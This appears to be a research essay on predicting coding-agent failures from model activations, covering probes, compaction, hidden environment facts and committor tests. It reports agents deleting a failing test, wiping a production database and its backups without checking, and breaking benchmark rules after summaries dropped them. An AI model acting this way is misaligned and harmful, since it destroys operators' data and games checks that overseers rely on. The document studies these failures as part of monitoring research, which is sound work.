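In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?* (2025), Zur, Geiger and colleagues studied an ordinary language model, Llama-3.2 3B, as it solved ten multiple-choice algebra problems step by step. They estimated the true probability of each final answer at each token with the method from *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024), which substitutes the likely alternatives at a token, samples new continuations from each and counts the answers. These probabilities are the committor extended from two possible outcomes to several.

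Zur and colleagues then trained linear probes to predict this distribution from Llama's residual stream at the same token. At layer 8, the average KL divergence between the predicted and true distributions was 0.11, compared with 1.53 for a uniform guess and 0.85 for always naming the most common answer. A probe on the activations of a different model, Gemma-2 2B, run on the same text, reached 0.19, so most of the predictive information was not specific to Llama. The remaining gap may reflect something specific to how Llama would continue, but also Gemma's smaller size. The test used held-out tokens from the same ten problems as the training data. Neighbouring tokens have similar activations and outcome distributions, so the figures probably overstate how well such a probe would do on a new problem.

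*Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) reports a similar result for models that write long chains of reasoning. A linear probe predicted the probability of a later behaviour much more accurately than always guessing the dataset's average. The features that predicted a behaviour differed from those that detected it after it happened. If the same holds for agents, a probe trained to recognize completed mistakes may be poor at predicting future ones.

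Even a perfect reading of q at one token may be outdated by the next. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* found single tokens in GPT-3.5's output after which the model went from low to high confidence in a final answer. Zur and colleagues show a case where the token "loss" sharply shifts the distribution towards the wrong answer, "3% loss". The activations just before such a token can contain the probabilities of the alternatives, but not which one the sampler will pick.

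### Why the model need not carry facts forward

A recurrent network has to fit everything it will need later into its current state. Shai and colleagues cite a theorem showing this and suggest that the layers at each position of a transformer may have to meet the same requirement. But a transformer can also attend back to the position where a fact first appeared when that fact becomes relevant. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) concludes that next-token training gives a transformer no inherent incentive to compress its history into a compact state, defined as a function of the history that is sufficient for predicting all future tokens. The paper proposes to obtain such a state by also training the model to predict its own next hidden vector.

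*The Belief State Transformer* (2024) pursues the same goal with a second network that reads text backwards and an extra training objective, predicting the previous token. The paper reports that neither ordinary forward training nor training to predict several tokens at once produces a compact belief state. On the task of finding a path through a star-shaped graph, removing either the backward network or the extra objective left the model guessing among the possible paths.

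This is compatible with what Shai and colleagues found, because almost every distinction in their data affects some token within the next few positions, whereas a fact in an agent run may stay irrelevant for thousands of tokens.

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) demonstrates this kind of lookup in a small model. At each position n, a two-layer transformer received a random number x_n and a switch. The correct output was x_n when the switch was off and the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten inputs when it was on. In one version the switch was on only 1% of the time, so a given sine had about a 10% chance of ever being needed. The model still learned to compute each sine as soon as it received the input. After the first layer, the vector at each position contained the sine of its own input and none of the earlier ones. The model collected the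 ten earlier sines in the second layer.

To measure how much a model prepares for the future, Wu and colleagues trained a second, "myopic" version in which errors at later positions could not change how the model processed earlier ones. With the 1% switch, its loss was 1.10, close to the 1.26 of a model that always outputs zero, while the ordinary model reached 0.096. The model therefore needed to plan ahead to do well in this task, but the prepared results stayed at the positions where it had computed them, so evidence of planning does not show that the latest vector contains the earlier context.

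On natural language, the restriction mattered far less. GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training, 3.40 with myopic training and 5.33 when it could not use earlier positions at all. The myopic version kept about 94% of the benefit of having a context, so most of what made earlier positions useful was a by-product of predicting the token right after them. Wu and colleagues found that preparation for later tokens became more important in larger models, up to the largest they tested (2.8 billion parameters). Their sequences were only 64 tokens long, so the results are hard to extrapolate to today's agents. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that the task also matters. A model's processing of the prompt was informative about only the next few tokens when the data followed a simple grammar, but about much later ones when the model had to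 find a path.

To see how lookup affects failure prediction, suppose two coding agents are 30 steps into the same task, and their contexts differ in one line of the initial instructions. If the first agent finds a file called legacy.conf, it must ask for permission before editing anything. The second agent has no such rule. Neither has found the file yet, so the rule makes almost no difference to the next token. If the file turns up at step 50, the model can attend to the rule then, so the last-token activation at step 30 doesn't need to contain it.

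The rule still changes q. Suppose 30% of repositories contain the file, and an agent without the rule fails with probability 0.1. An agent with the rule breaks it half the time when the file turns up, and breaking it counts as a failure. With the rule, q is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.235. If both kinds of run are equally common and the vector does not contain the rule, a probe can do no better than output the average, 0.1675, for both.

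In this example, the missing rule adds only about 0.005 to the expected Brier score because the file usually does not turn up. If it turned up more often, the rule would affect q more, but it would also be more useful for the model to take the rule into account early. When the file appears, q rises to 0.55 in the run with the rule. If the model attends to the rule at that point, a probe may detect the change. If it doesn't, the vector may still lack the rule and the agent is likely to violate it, so the probe would miss a run that is about to fail.

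The agent that deleted a failing test is a harder case for the last-token activation. The deletion immediately has a large effect on q, but the agent may never need to refer to it again. If it doesn't, information about the deletion does little to help the model predict the agent's text, so the last-token activation may not retain it.

### How much one vector can hold

Stored activations have finite precision, which limits how much information one vector can hold. If a model's residual stream has 2,048 numbers of 16 bits each, one vector holds 32,768 bits. Identifying one token from a vocabulary of 150,000 takes log2(150,000) ≈ 17.2 bits, so the vector has enough bits to distinguish all sequences of up to about 1,900 arbitrary tokens. A coding run may have 36,000 tokens, which would take about 619,000 bits. Many possible contexts of that length must therefore share a vector.

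The vectors at the last position from all layers together hold much more, about 1.3 million bits in a 40-layer model, which is enough for 76,000 arbitrary tokens. The table also includes the same calculation for Llama-3.1-70B, the model Mehta and Datta used, whose residual stream has 8,192 numbers.

| | Example model | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Bits in one vector | 32,768 | 131,072 |
| Arbitrary tokens one vector can identify | 1,900 | 7,700 |
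| Layers | 40 | 80 |
| Bits in all layers at the last position | 1.3 million | 10.5 million |
| Arbitrary tokens all layers can identify | 76,000 | 618,000 |

A single vector therefore has too few bits to distinguish all possible long runs, but the vectors from all layers together have enough. These bit counts are only upper limits on how much of the context the activations can record, and a model is unlikely to use every bit for that.

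The limit does not contradict the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues, because real numbers have infinitely many digits, so a vector of them can distinguish any number of contexts. Rounding makes that number finite, and they mention quantization as one way to produce collisions. Their experiments found no collisions in about five billion pairs of prompts, including for models with weights rounded to 4 or 8 bits. But a search of this size was very unlikely to find the collisions that counting predicts. If each prompt had a random 64-bit label, the expected number of matches among five billion pairs would be only about 3 × 10^−10. The experiments therefore show that the vectors do not collapse on ordinary prompts, but provide no evidence that a vector can identify a context of 36,000 tokens.

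Real transcripts also compress much better than arbitrary token sequences. A vector of 32,768 bits can hold a 36,000-token run if an ideal compressor needs no more than 0.9 bits per token. Fluent English needs several times that, but agent transcripts repeat file contents and command output, so some of them might fit.

Predicting failure does not require the whole context. A single one of the vector's 2,048 numbers could hold q to about two decimal places, so the counting limit does not prevent the vector from being sufficient for predicting failure. The limit is a serious obstacle to the vector being an exact Markov state, because a user can later ask about any detail of the text, and the state would have to contain the answer.

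### Whether similar vectors mean that an agent is right

If the latest vector mostly reflects what the agent is about to do, it may be a better guide to whether the agent has settled on a course than to whether that course is correct. Mehta and Datta tested this with Llama-3.1-70B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several articles. The agent, which could search for and retrieve articles, attempted each of 100 questions ten times, with some randomness in its output. At the end of each step, they saved the last written token's residual stream at the embedding layer and every eighth layer up to layer 80. They then measured the cosine similarity of these vectors across the ten runs.

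Questions with more similar vectors at step 4 had runs that varied less afterwards. At layer 40, the correlation between similarity and variation in the number of steps was −0.35. The strongest correlation at step 4 was −0.65 for Qwen-2.5-72B, at layer 64. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, the correlation for Llama was −0.83 at step 3. Within HotpotQA, the layer-40 correlation appeared only in the easier half of the questions (−0.57, compared with −0.02 for the harder half).

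Similarity did not indicate whether the answer the agent had settled on was right or wrong. Mehta and Datta compared 62 questions that the agent usually answered correctly with 21 that it usually got wrong while mostly repeating the same answer. Average similarity was 0.903 for the correct group and 0.932 for the wrong group, a difference well within chance.

The vectors may also have been similar simply because the runs had read similar articles. The overlap in retrieved text predicted variability better than the activations did (−0.63), and once Mehta and Datta controlled for it, the activations added almost nothing. In a further experiment, they inserted neutral filler text at step 3, which raised the average similarity from 0.922 to 0.979 without making the runs more consistent. Shared text is therefore enough to make the vectors similar, and high similarity is weak evidence that an agent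 has settled on a course of action.

Linear probes on individual runs did no better at identifying correct answers, with AUROCs between 0.34 and 0.56. But this was a weak test, because only 13 questions had both correct and wrong runs from which a probe could learn the difference on the same question. All ten runs were correct on another 64 questions and wrong on the remaining 23. The researchers did not try vectors pooled over several tokens.

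The token at which a probe reads the vector probably matters too. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) found that across 1,004 decisions, an agent's preferred action changed six times on average before it settled, typically around the middle of its reasoning. A vector from an early token may therefore reflect a plan that the agent drops a few sentences later.

### Reading more than one position

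A probe can also read the vectors at earlier positions, where earlier facts remain, but it then has to combine many vectors into one score. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) compares ways of doing this. Its probes use activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the model's input.

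The simplest method applies the same linear score to the vector x_j at each of n tokens and averages the results:

score = (1/n) Σ w·x_j.

In a long context this dilutes a single suspicious token, just as averaging dilutes single cache entries. An attention probe uses a weighted average instead and learns which tokens deserve weight. It first passes each vector through a small neural network to get y_j, and then computes

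score = Σ a_j (v·y_j), where a_j = exp(u·y_j) / Σ_k exp(u·y_k).

The researcher trains the vectors u and v together with the network. Several such heads can run in parallel, and their scores are added together.

Long contexts remain a problem because the weights must sum to one. Suppose the relevant token has u·y = 8 and all others have 0. The relevant token's weight is 0.75 in a context of 1,000 tokens but only 0.03 in a context of 100,000, where the other tokens determine almost the whole score. Kramár and colleagues found that attention probes raised too many false alarms on long contexts.

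Their alternative, called MultiMax, takes the highest value of v·y_j over all tokens for each head and adds up these maxima, which irrelevant tokens cannot dilute. They also tested a version that computes attention-weighted averages within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest one. Trained on short prompts, MultiMax probes classified long ones more accurately than earlier designs, including those that average over all tokens. Training directly on long prompts gave similar results but cost more than ten times as much. The best probes performed about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to classify the same requests, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The probes also needed varied training data to work across different kinds of input, and they remained vulnerable to attackers who adapted to them.

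Using the maximum probe score across tokens makes false alarms more likely as the context gets longer. If one harmless token in 100,000 exceeds the threshold, a harmless context of 100,000 tokens has a 63% chance of triggering the probe.

It is also uncertain how far these results carry over to failure prediction. A request for malware usually contains a passage that is suspicious by itself, but an agent's failure may depend on the order of events. For example, deleting a test is harmless if the agent restores it afterwards, but not if the restoration came before the deletion. An average, an attention probe and MultiMax all give the same score whatever order the token vectors are in, so they can detect the order of events only if the model has already encoded it in individual vectors. This can happen, since attention lets the vector at the second command draw on the first, but it isn't guaranteed.

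A sequence model over steps, such as a small recurrent network, could track the order itself. It would read one activation vector at the end of each step and update its own summary, which would meet the update requirement that the last-token activation does not meet in practice. It might also detect the deleted test, because the vector at the point where the agent writes the delete command very likely reflects the deletion, and the network can carry this information forward even if later vectors lose it. The network would have more trouble with the rule about legacy.conf, because if the rule is in the middle of a long prompt, the vector at the end of the first step may already lack it.

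Richer probes also need more training data, and their successes are harder to interpret. Wu and colleagues note that a probe can overstate what a model represents if the probe learns to do the task itself. A large enough network that reads the activations at every position could reconstruct the transcript and predict failure from that. Its accuracy would be useful for forecasting but would reveal little about what the model had computed. A useful control is to train the same probe on another model's activations for the same text, as Zur and colleagues did with Gemma.

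## What activations cannot show about the environment

Even a probe that recovered every token of the context would miss facts that aren't in the context. Suppose an agent is about to run a migration, a script that changes the structure of a database, and nothing it has read shows whether the database is the live one that customers use or a test copy. The database is live in 20% of runs with this context. The migration leads to failure with probability 0.9 on the live database, where other programs are writing to the same tables, and 0.05 on a test copy. The probability of failure given the context is therefore 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.22. The context, KV cache and activations are the same in both cases, so 0.22 is the best forecast anyone can make from them alone.

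### Two standards for a forecast

The joint state of a run consists of the context, the environment and the condition of the harness, such as its step limit and its rules for shortening the context. If the weights and the sampling rule stay fixed, the joint state determines the probabilities of the next token, the next tool output and the harness's next intervention. It is therefore a Markov state of the whole run, whereas the cache is a Markov state only of the model, given its inputs. The joint state is an idealization, because the environment includes other people, whose intentions no one can record.

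Let s stand for everything in the joint state apart from the context. A run has exactly one s at any moment, so the probability of failure is a sum over the possibilities:

q(context) = Σ P(s and failure | context) = Σ P(s | context) q(context, s).

This is the earlier average over environments, with the harness now included. Adding the activations does not change the average because, except when caches are reused, the model computes them from the context. A model may have learned in training that a server called db-prod-1 is usually live, and a linear probe may easily recover this from its activations. But an ideal forecaster would already infer it from the server's name in the context.

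There are thus two standards for a failure forecast. The best forecast from the transcript is q(context), and the best forecast from the joint state is q(context, s). For the migration they give:

| What the forecaster knows | Forecast | Lowest expected squared error | AUROC on these runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The context, the cache or both | 0.22 | 0.172 | 0.50 |
| The joint state | 0.90 or 0.05 | 0.056 | 0.90 |

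The first error is 0.22 × 0.78. The second is the average of 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.05 × 0.95, weighted by 0.2 and 0.8. The difference of 0.116 is the variance of q(context, s) over the two kinds of database, and improving the probe cannot remove it. The remaining 0.056 comes from chance events that even the joint state does not determine.

A probe that outputs 0.22 is exactly right when measured against q(context), but when measured against q(context, s) it is off by 0.68 if the database is live and by 0.17 if it is not. An evaluator who confuses the two standards would count it as a flaw in the activations that they lack a fact that was never in the context. This is an easy mistake to make, because restoring one saved environment and sampling continuations from it estimates q(context, s) for that environment, not q(context).

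The missing fact may be easy to obtain. An operator who knows which database the agent's credentials give access to can provide the forecaster with this one bit along with the activations. The agent can also query the database, which brings the fact from s into the context.

### Facts outside the transcript

An accident at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, shows how an unobserved fact can decide the outcome. Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, reports that in April 2026 an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's production database with a single call to its cloud provider. According to the agent's own account afterwards, it guessed that deleting a storage volume in the test environment would affect only that environment, and did not check whether other environments shared the volume. Techzine's *AI agent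 deleted production environment after acting autonomously* adds that the agent's access token had broader permissions than its purpose required, and that the backups were on the same volume as the data. According to the founder's post in Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026), the provider did not ask for confirmation.

A model's explanation after the event is weak evidence of what it computed at the time, but the facts that made the deletion so damaging were in the infrastructure, and the agent had apparently not looked them up. The transcript did show a warning sign, which was that the agent was about to irreversibly delete something without checking what it was. If such actions often go wrong, q(context) is high. A good probe might detect the missing check, but it could not distinguish this run from one in which the volume really was separate.

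A model can also form a false belief about its environment. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports that in July Claude Opus 5 mistook a production environment for a test one, and backups saved only part of the data. If the activations in such a run represent the production database as a test copy, a probe that reads them accurately will forecast a low risk.

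Other facts go out of date after the agent has read them. Suppose an agent checks that no other program is using a table and then waits for a long build to finish. If a scheduled job has a 1% chance each minute of starting to write to the table, the chance that it has started within half an hour is 26%. The context still contains only the original check. Unless some output includes the time, the activations are the same after one minute of waiting as after thirty.

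Whether the agent fails also depends on future inputs from people and other agents. Two users could have identical conversations with a coding agent up to step 40, after which one reviews every change and the other accepts everything. q(context) averages over both kinds of user, weighted by how likely each is given the conversation so far. A second agent in the same repository may be about to rename a function that the first agent has just called.

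Activations also cannot show what hidden tests require if the context doesn't reveal it. Suppose a task asks for a sorted list of names without saying whether capital and small letters count as equal. If half of the possible hidden test suites treat them as equal, a solution that distinguishes them has q(context) = 0.5, while its q(context, s) is 0 or 1. Unlike a scheduled job, the tests stay the same across all runs on a task, so a probe trained on earlier runs of that task can learn from their outcomes what the tests require. The probe's weights then contain information about the environment that the context lacks, but this advantage disappears on a new task.

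### What the harness adds and removes

The harness controls how long a run may last. In coding runs collected for *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (Silva, Tu and Monperrus, 2026), it allowed at most 100 steps, with up to 180 seconds for each tool call. The steps remaining depend on the steps taken, which appear in the context, and on the step limit, which may not. If an operator lowers an unstated limit from 100 to 60, an agent at step 55 has the same activations as it would under the old limit, but 5 steps left instead of 45.

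The harness can insert misleading text about the time. For *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents ten hours on PaperBench, a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce the results of a machine-learning paper. Whenever an agent stopped calling tools, the harness sent it a message that it had plenty of time left and should continue. They describe no exception for the last few minutes, when the message would have been false.

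The harness's rules for compaction are also part of the joint state. Some systems, such as the one in *CompactionRL* (2026), keep the most recent turns alongside the summary. Salle and colleagues varied the number of tokens at which compaction begins, with the model and tasks held fixed. On PaperBench, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 on average when compaction began at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 when it began at 260,000 or later. An agent with 150,000 tokens in its context could have the same activations under both settings but different chances of failing.

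The threshold made no measurable difference for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, so its importance depends on the model. The experiment covered only three papers, with two runs for each configuration. When a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote the summaries, GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while Claude Opus 4.6's score stayed within the margin of error.

Compaction can remove rules as well as facts. In ProgramBench, another benchmark in the study, agents rebuild a program from its documentation and an executable copy. Under three rules, they may not copy the original, use the internet or submit work derived from the original. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the summary prompt included an instruction to keep constraints. Later summaries drew on earlier ones, so an omitted rule rarely came back.

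Suppose the agent fails if it breaks a certain rule. It breaks the rule with probability 0.05 if the rule is in the context and 0.30 if it is not, and the first summary omits the rule with probability 0.31. Just before compaction, q, the probability of failure, is 0.69 × 0.05 + 0.31 × 0.30 ≈ 0.13. Just afterwards, it is 0.05 if the summary kept the rule and 0.30 if it did not. A monitor that kept the old transcript can determine which by comparing it with the summary. A probe on the new activations cannot distinguish a run that lost the rule from one that never had it, although only the first run can fail by breaking it.

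The figure of 0.30 is invented. In Salle and colleagues' runs, cheating began before the first compaction, so their results do not show that losing rules causes cheating. Omitting rules from the summaries could have contributed to later cheating, but an agent that is already breaking a rule may also be less likely to include that rule in a summary.

In real use, compaction mostly removes the instructions that are hardest to recover. Salle and colleagues examined 44 coding sessions with human users and extracted 269 constraints that the users had set. The next summary dropped 19% of them overall, but the rate varied widely:

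- 6% of requirements for what to build;
- 36% of instructions about how to work;
- 37% of instructions about what to leave alone.

Language models extracted and labelled the constraints, and a judge model from another family estimated the overall loss at 24.5%. The agent can often recover the first kind of constraint from files on disk, which show what it has built but usually not that a user said to leave the payment system alone. Compaction may therefore worsen predictions of harmful actions more than predictions of unfinished work.

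*Governance Decay* (2026) distinguishes this deletion from attention dilution, in which a model follows a rule less reliably as the context grows. Dilution leaves the rule's keys and values in the cache, where a probe over all positions could find them, while deletion removes them.

A summary can also introduce errors. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) surveys 29 compaction prompts from widely used agent systems and finds that most ask for decisions and next steps. The paper argues that after compaction, the agent cannot distinguish a plan the summarizer wrote from a fact the environment established. For example, a summary might list "back up the table, then migrate" in a way that suggests the backup already exists. The activations computed from this summary could then represent the backup as existing when no one has made it.

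Saving the old context to a file avoids some of these losses only if the agent opens the file. Salle and colleagues tested a harness that wrote the complete history to disk before each compaction and told the agent where it was. This barely changed the PaperBench scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but it lowered GPT-5.3-Codex's score from 0.38 to about 0.24. A memory file is part of the environment until the agent reads it, so a forecaster has to consider both its contents and whether the agent will read it.

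### What activations reveal about the code

Activations can still contain a good deal of information about the environment, because the agent reads files, writes edits and sees the output of its own tests. A model can use this information to estimate facts it has not observed, including the result of a hidden test.

Silva and colleagues looked for such estimates in 22,714 coding runs. Two open models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, attempted 1,231 tasks from two benchmarks, SWE-Bench-Verified and SWE-Bench-Pro, up to ten times each. After every edit, the researchers evaluated the program on four points:

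- whether it parsed or compiled;
- whether it passed the benchmark's tests;
- whether fewer tests failed than at the start;
- whether any test that had passed at the start now failed.

They saved the residual stream from five of the 40 layers at every fifth token the model wrote, and trained a separate logistic regression on it for each property. They gave each token the label of the most recent edit before it.

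The table gives the AUROC for predicting whether the current code passed the tests. The last column shows the best result for a probe trained on the other benchmark.

| Model and benchmark | Layer 1 | Best layer | Trained on the other benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laguna-XS.2, Verified | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Laguna-XS.2, Pro | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Verified | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
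| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Pro | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.77 |

Probes did best on the middle layers, so the result does not come only from the word the model has just written. They reached 0.84 for the number of failing tests and 0.79 for newly broken tests. Probes for whether the code parsed scored below 0.60 on SWE-Bench-Verified, where more than 92% of the labels were positive.

Silva and colleagues kept all runs on a task in the same data split, so a probe could not score well on the test set by memorizing which tasks had passing code. When they retrained the probes on shuffled labels, the AUROC fell to 0.50. Task difficulty could still explain the probes' accuracy, because a probe can beat chance by giving high scores to all runs on easy tasks, even if it cannot distinguish good code from bad code on the same task. The study has no within-task comparison and no text-only baseline. In *Disentangling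 Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) trained probes on early steps of the SWE-Bench-Verified runs to predict the final outcome. The probes' within-task AUROC averaged only 0.51.

A probe could also do better than chance by detecting whether the agent has edited anything yet. Before the first edit, the label describes the original program, which fails the tests because the task is to repair it. Detecting this would help within a single task too, so comparing vectors taken after the same number of edits would be more informative.

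Silva and colleagues also trained probes to predict the state of the program k steps later, which they call the latent programming horizon. For Laguna, the AUROC for predicting whether the program would pass the tests fell from about 0.77 at k = 0 to 0.55 at k = 25 on SWE-Bench-Verified, and from 0.82 to 0.65 on SWE-Bench-Pro. It then levelled off at about 0.52 and 0.60 out to 50 steps. They conclude that the activations anticipate edits up to roughly 25 steps ahead.

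These numbers are weaker evidence of anticipation than they appear. The median run had 52 steps and only two edits, and a label can change only when the agent edits the code. The program is therefore often unchanged 10 steps later, and in those cases a probe that reads the present state also predicts the future one. Task difficulty also stays constant during a run, which could explain why the curves level off above 0.5. A stricter test would count only cases in which the agent edits the code between the reading and the predicted step, and would compare the probe with a forecast from the code's current test result.

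Even if the probes do detect code quality, they detect an estimate that the model formed from its context. The label also describes the current program, and an agent can still repair a failing program or break a passing one.

### When the agent's estimate is wrong

*World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* directly compares an agent's estimate of its environment with the true state. The agent kept a written description of its world, including which doors were open and which keys it held. At each step, one model call chose an action based on this description, a second updated the description from the new observation, and a third checked the action but could not change it. The researchers could check every description for accuracy because the environments were simulated.

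*World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* defines the loss of the world state as the first time that average agreement over a short window falls below one half. Across three environments and two models (Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini), this loss came before the first invalid action in 71–78% of failed runs near the difficulty at which success collapsed, at the same step in 22–26%, and later in at most 3%. The median lead was two steps. Average agreement fell from 79–88% three steps before the first invalid action to 37–46% at that action.

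These descriptions were text, so the study does not establish what the activations contained. It does show that an agent can act on a largely wrong estimate of the state of the world. A perfect probe would recover that estimate, but the risk of failure depends on how far the estimate is from the truth, and the researchers needed the simulator to measure that.

A monitor without a simulator might still detect some of these errors. If earlier observations contradict the description, the transcript is enough to reveal the mistake, and the model's activations may reflect the conflict. But if a door closed without the agent observing it, neither the transcript nor the activations can show that it closed. The study does not separate these two cases.

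### Why a probe can fail in a new environment

In the sum for q(context), P(s | context) depends on where the agent works, while q(context, s) does not, because s includes everything relevant outside the context. If half of the databases at a new company are live, the correct forecast for the migration rises from 0.22 to 0.475. The model, the context and the activations have not changed, so a probe trained under the old conditions still outputs 0.22. The error may not show up in AUROC, because the runs may keep the same order of risk.

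An environment can also change the activations by giving the model inputs unlike those in the probe's training data. Mahato and Ren (2026) studied this in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, using OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. In simulation, it attempted five tasks 20 times each. It succeeded in 57 of the 100 attempts with normal images and in 17 when a black rectangle covered part of each image.

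Mahato and Ren trained a logistic probe on activations from inside the feedforward blocks of runs with the rectangle, to distinguish the steps shortly before a failure from earlier steps. On failed runs with the rectangle, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.972 at layer 16. A baseline that measured how much the robot's actions varied under small changes to the image reached 0.496. When they shifted the images to imitate camera jitter without retraining the probe, its AUROC fell to 0.689.

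The AUROC of 0.972 probably overestimates performance on new runs, because the training and test runs shared the same tasks, starting positions and random seed. It also measures only how well the probe ranks steps within failed runs, not how well it distinguishes failed runs from successful ones. If none of the failure detectors fired, the researchers dated the failure to when time ran out, so a probe could do well by recognizing that a run had gone on for long. Mahato and Ren acknowledge that the probe may be detecting task progress or image quality.

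The jitter runs used the same tasks, starting positions, seed and simulated physics, so none of these can explain the drop to 0.689. The jitter changed the images the model received, and hence its activations and actions, and the probe's learned boundary separated the steps less well. A third condition, which altered the colours, could not test the probe because no run failed. This is odd, since 43 of the 100 runs with normal images failed.

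A warning threshold can become unsuitable in the same way. Mahato and Ren set their threshold at the 95th percentile of the probe's scores on runs with normal images. Even on those runs, the layer-16 probe averaged 3.32 new warnings per run. A threshold at that percentile is bound to produce some warnings, and if a new camera or room raises the scores generally, it will produce more, even if the robot doesn't fail more often.

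## Testing a candidate state by sampling continuations

An evaluator can test whether a summary is sufficient for predicting failure by saving many points with the same summary, sampling fresh continuations from each and comparing the failure rates. The test comes from molecular simulation, where researchers call it committor analysis and use it to check whether a simple measurement captures what determines the course of a molecular process.

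### The test in molecular simulation

In 1999, Geissler, Dellago and Chandler reported that the distance between a positive and a negative ion in water is not enough to predict whether the pair will separate. In their simulations, the transition states, from which a pair is as likely to separate as to stay together, covered a broad range of distances. Ions in contact stayed together for about 20 picoseconds, but a standard theory that uses only the distance predicted about 3, because it left out energy barriers in the surrounding water.

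Ballard and Dellago, in *Toward the Mechanism of Ionic Dissociation in Water*, applied committor analysis to sodium chloride and also found that the distance between the ions was not enough to predict the outcome. They repeated the analysis with the water constrained in various ways and found that even water far from the ions affected the outcome.

*Autonomous artificial intelligence discovers mechanisms of molecular self-organization in virtual experiments* used the test to check its learned committors. For lithium chloride, the researchers ran 500 simulations from each of 763 configurations that the network had not trained on, and the observed rates agreed with the network's predictions. A formula that used only the distance between the ions worked when they were far apart but failed near the bound state. Adding three measurements of the nearby water made it accurate at all distances. For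 two protein helices in a cell membrane, however, two contacts between the helices predicted the outcome well without any measurement of the surrounding lipids, so whether a summary can omit the surroundings depends on the system.

With 500 simulations per configuration, chance shifts an observed rate by only about 0.02. Few people who evaluate agents can run that many continuations, so they have to separate real differences from sampling noise.

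### A worked example for agents

Suppose the candidate summary is the failure score of a probe. An evaluator could test it as follows:

1. Fix the model, the sampling settings, the harness and the definition of failure.
2. From runs outside the probe's training data, choose 50 points with a score close to 0.3, at most one per run.
3. At each point, save everything needed to resume the run.
4. Sample K = 20 continuations from each point with new random numbers, and let each one reach success or failure.
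5. Calculate the failure rate at each point and the standard deviation of the 50 rates.

If q = 0.3 at every point, the rates still differ by chance. Their variance is 0.3 × 0.7/20 = 0.0105, so their standard deviation is about 0.10. With only 50 points, the measured standard deviation would usually fall between 0.08 and 0.12.

Now suppose the evaluator measures 0.25. Let m be the average of the true probabilities and t their standard deviation. The variance of the observed rates is the variance of q plus the average sampling variance:

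variance = t² + E[q(1−q)]/K.

Since E[q(1−q)] = m(1−m) − t², this becomes

variance = t²(1 − 1/K) + m(1−m)/K.

The measured values give 0.0625 = 0.95t² + 0.0105, so t is about 0.23. This would happen, for example, if half of the points had q = 0.07 and the other half had q = 0.53. The score is then clearly insufficient, because points with the same score have very different values of q.

The squared spread t² is also the amount by which the expected Brier score would fall if the evaluator knew q exactly. A calibrated score of 0.3 has an expected Brier score of 0.21. About 0.055 of this comes from differences in q between points with the same score, and the remaining 0.155 comes from chance events after those points.

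The individual rates may help explain the spread. If they form two clusters, the evaluator can compare the transcripts in each and look for a fact that separates the clusters, such as a deleted test.

A test of this size misses small differences. A true spread of 0.06 would raise the expected standard deviation only from 0.10 to 0.12, which chance alone could produce. With 100 continuations per point, the same spread would raise it from 0.046 to 0.075, which is enough to detect. The evaluator must also repeat the test at other scores, since a probe may be sufficient among points it scores 0.3 but not among those it scores 0.7.

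### A calibrated probe can fail the test

A probe is calibrated if, among points with score p, a fraction p go on to fail. Calibration therefore concerns only the average of q at each score, while sufficiency requires that q not vary at all among points with the same score. Here are four possibilities for points that a probe scores 0.3:

| True failure probabilities | Calibrated at 0.3? | Sufficient at 0.3? |
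|---|---|---|
| All 0.30 | Yes | Yes |
| All 0.45 | No | Yes |
| Half 0.07, half 0.53 | Yes | No |
| Half 0.20, half 0.70 | No | No |

If every point scored 0.3 has a true probability of q = 0.45, the evaluator can correct the forecast by replacing 0.3 with 0.45. If the true probabilities differ, no single replacement can correct the forecast for all of the points, because they all have the same score and the evaluator cannot use it to tell which have the higher probability.

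Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026) prove in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* that a common measure of calibration error does not detect this problem. In their example, half of the histories lead to success with probability 0.2 and half with probability 0.8. A forecaster who always predicts 0.5 has zero calibration error, and so does one who predicts the exact probability for each history. The constant forecast would clearly fail a committor test with 20 continuations per point, because the observed success rates would have a standard deviation of about 0.31, compared with about 0.11 if the score of 0.5 were sufficient.

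One of their experiments comes close to this. They asked an agent running Gemma 4 31B to state its confidence at each step of 201 customer-service tasks from Tau2-Bench. Its answers clustered near 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00. The researchers then used Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve to convert stated confidence into a probability. This greatly reduced the forecasts' measured probability error, but they were still barely better than always forecasting the average success rate. The recalibrated confidence had the right scale but carried almost no information about which runs would succeed.

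### Restoring or redrawing the environment

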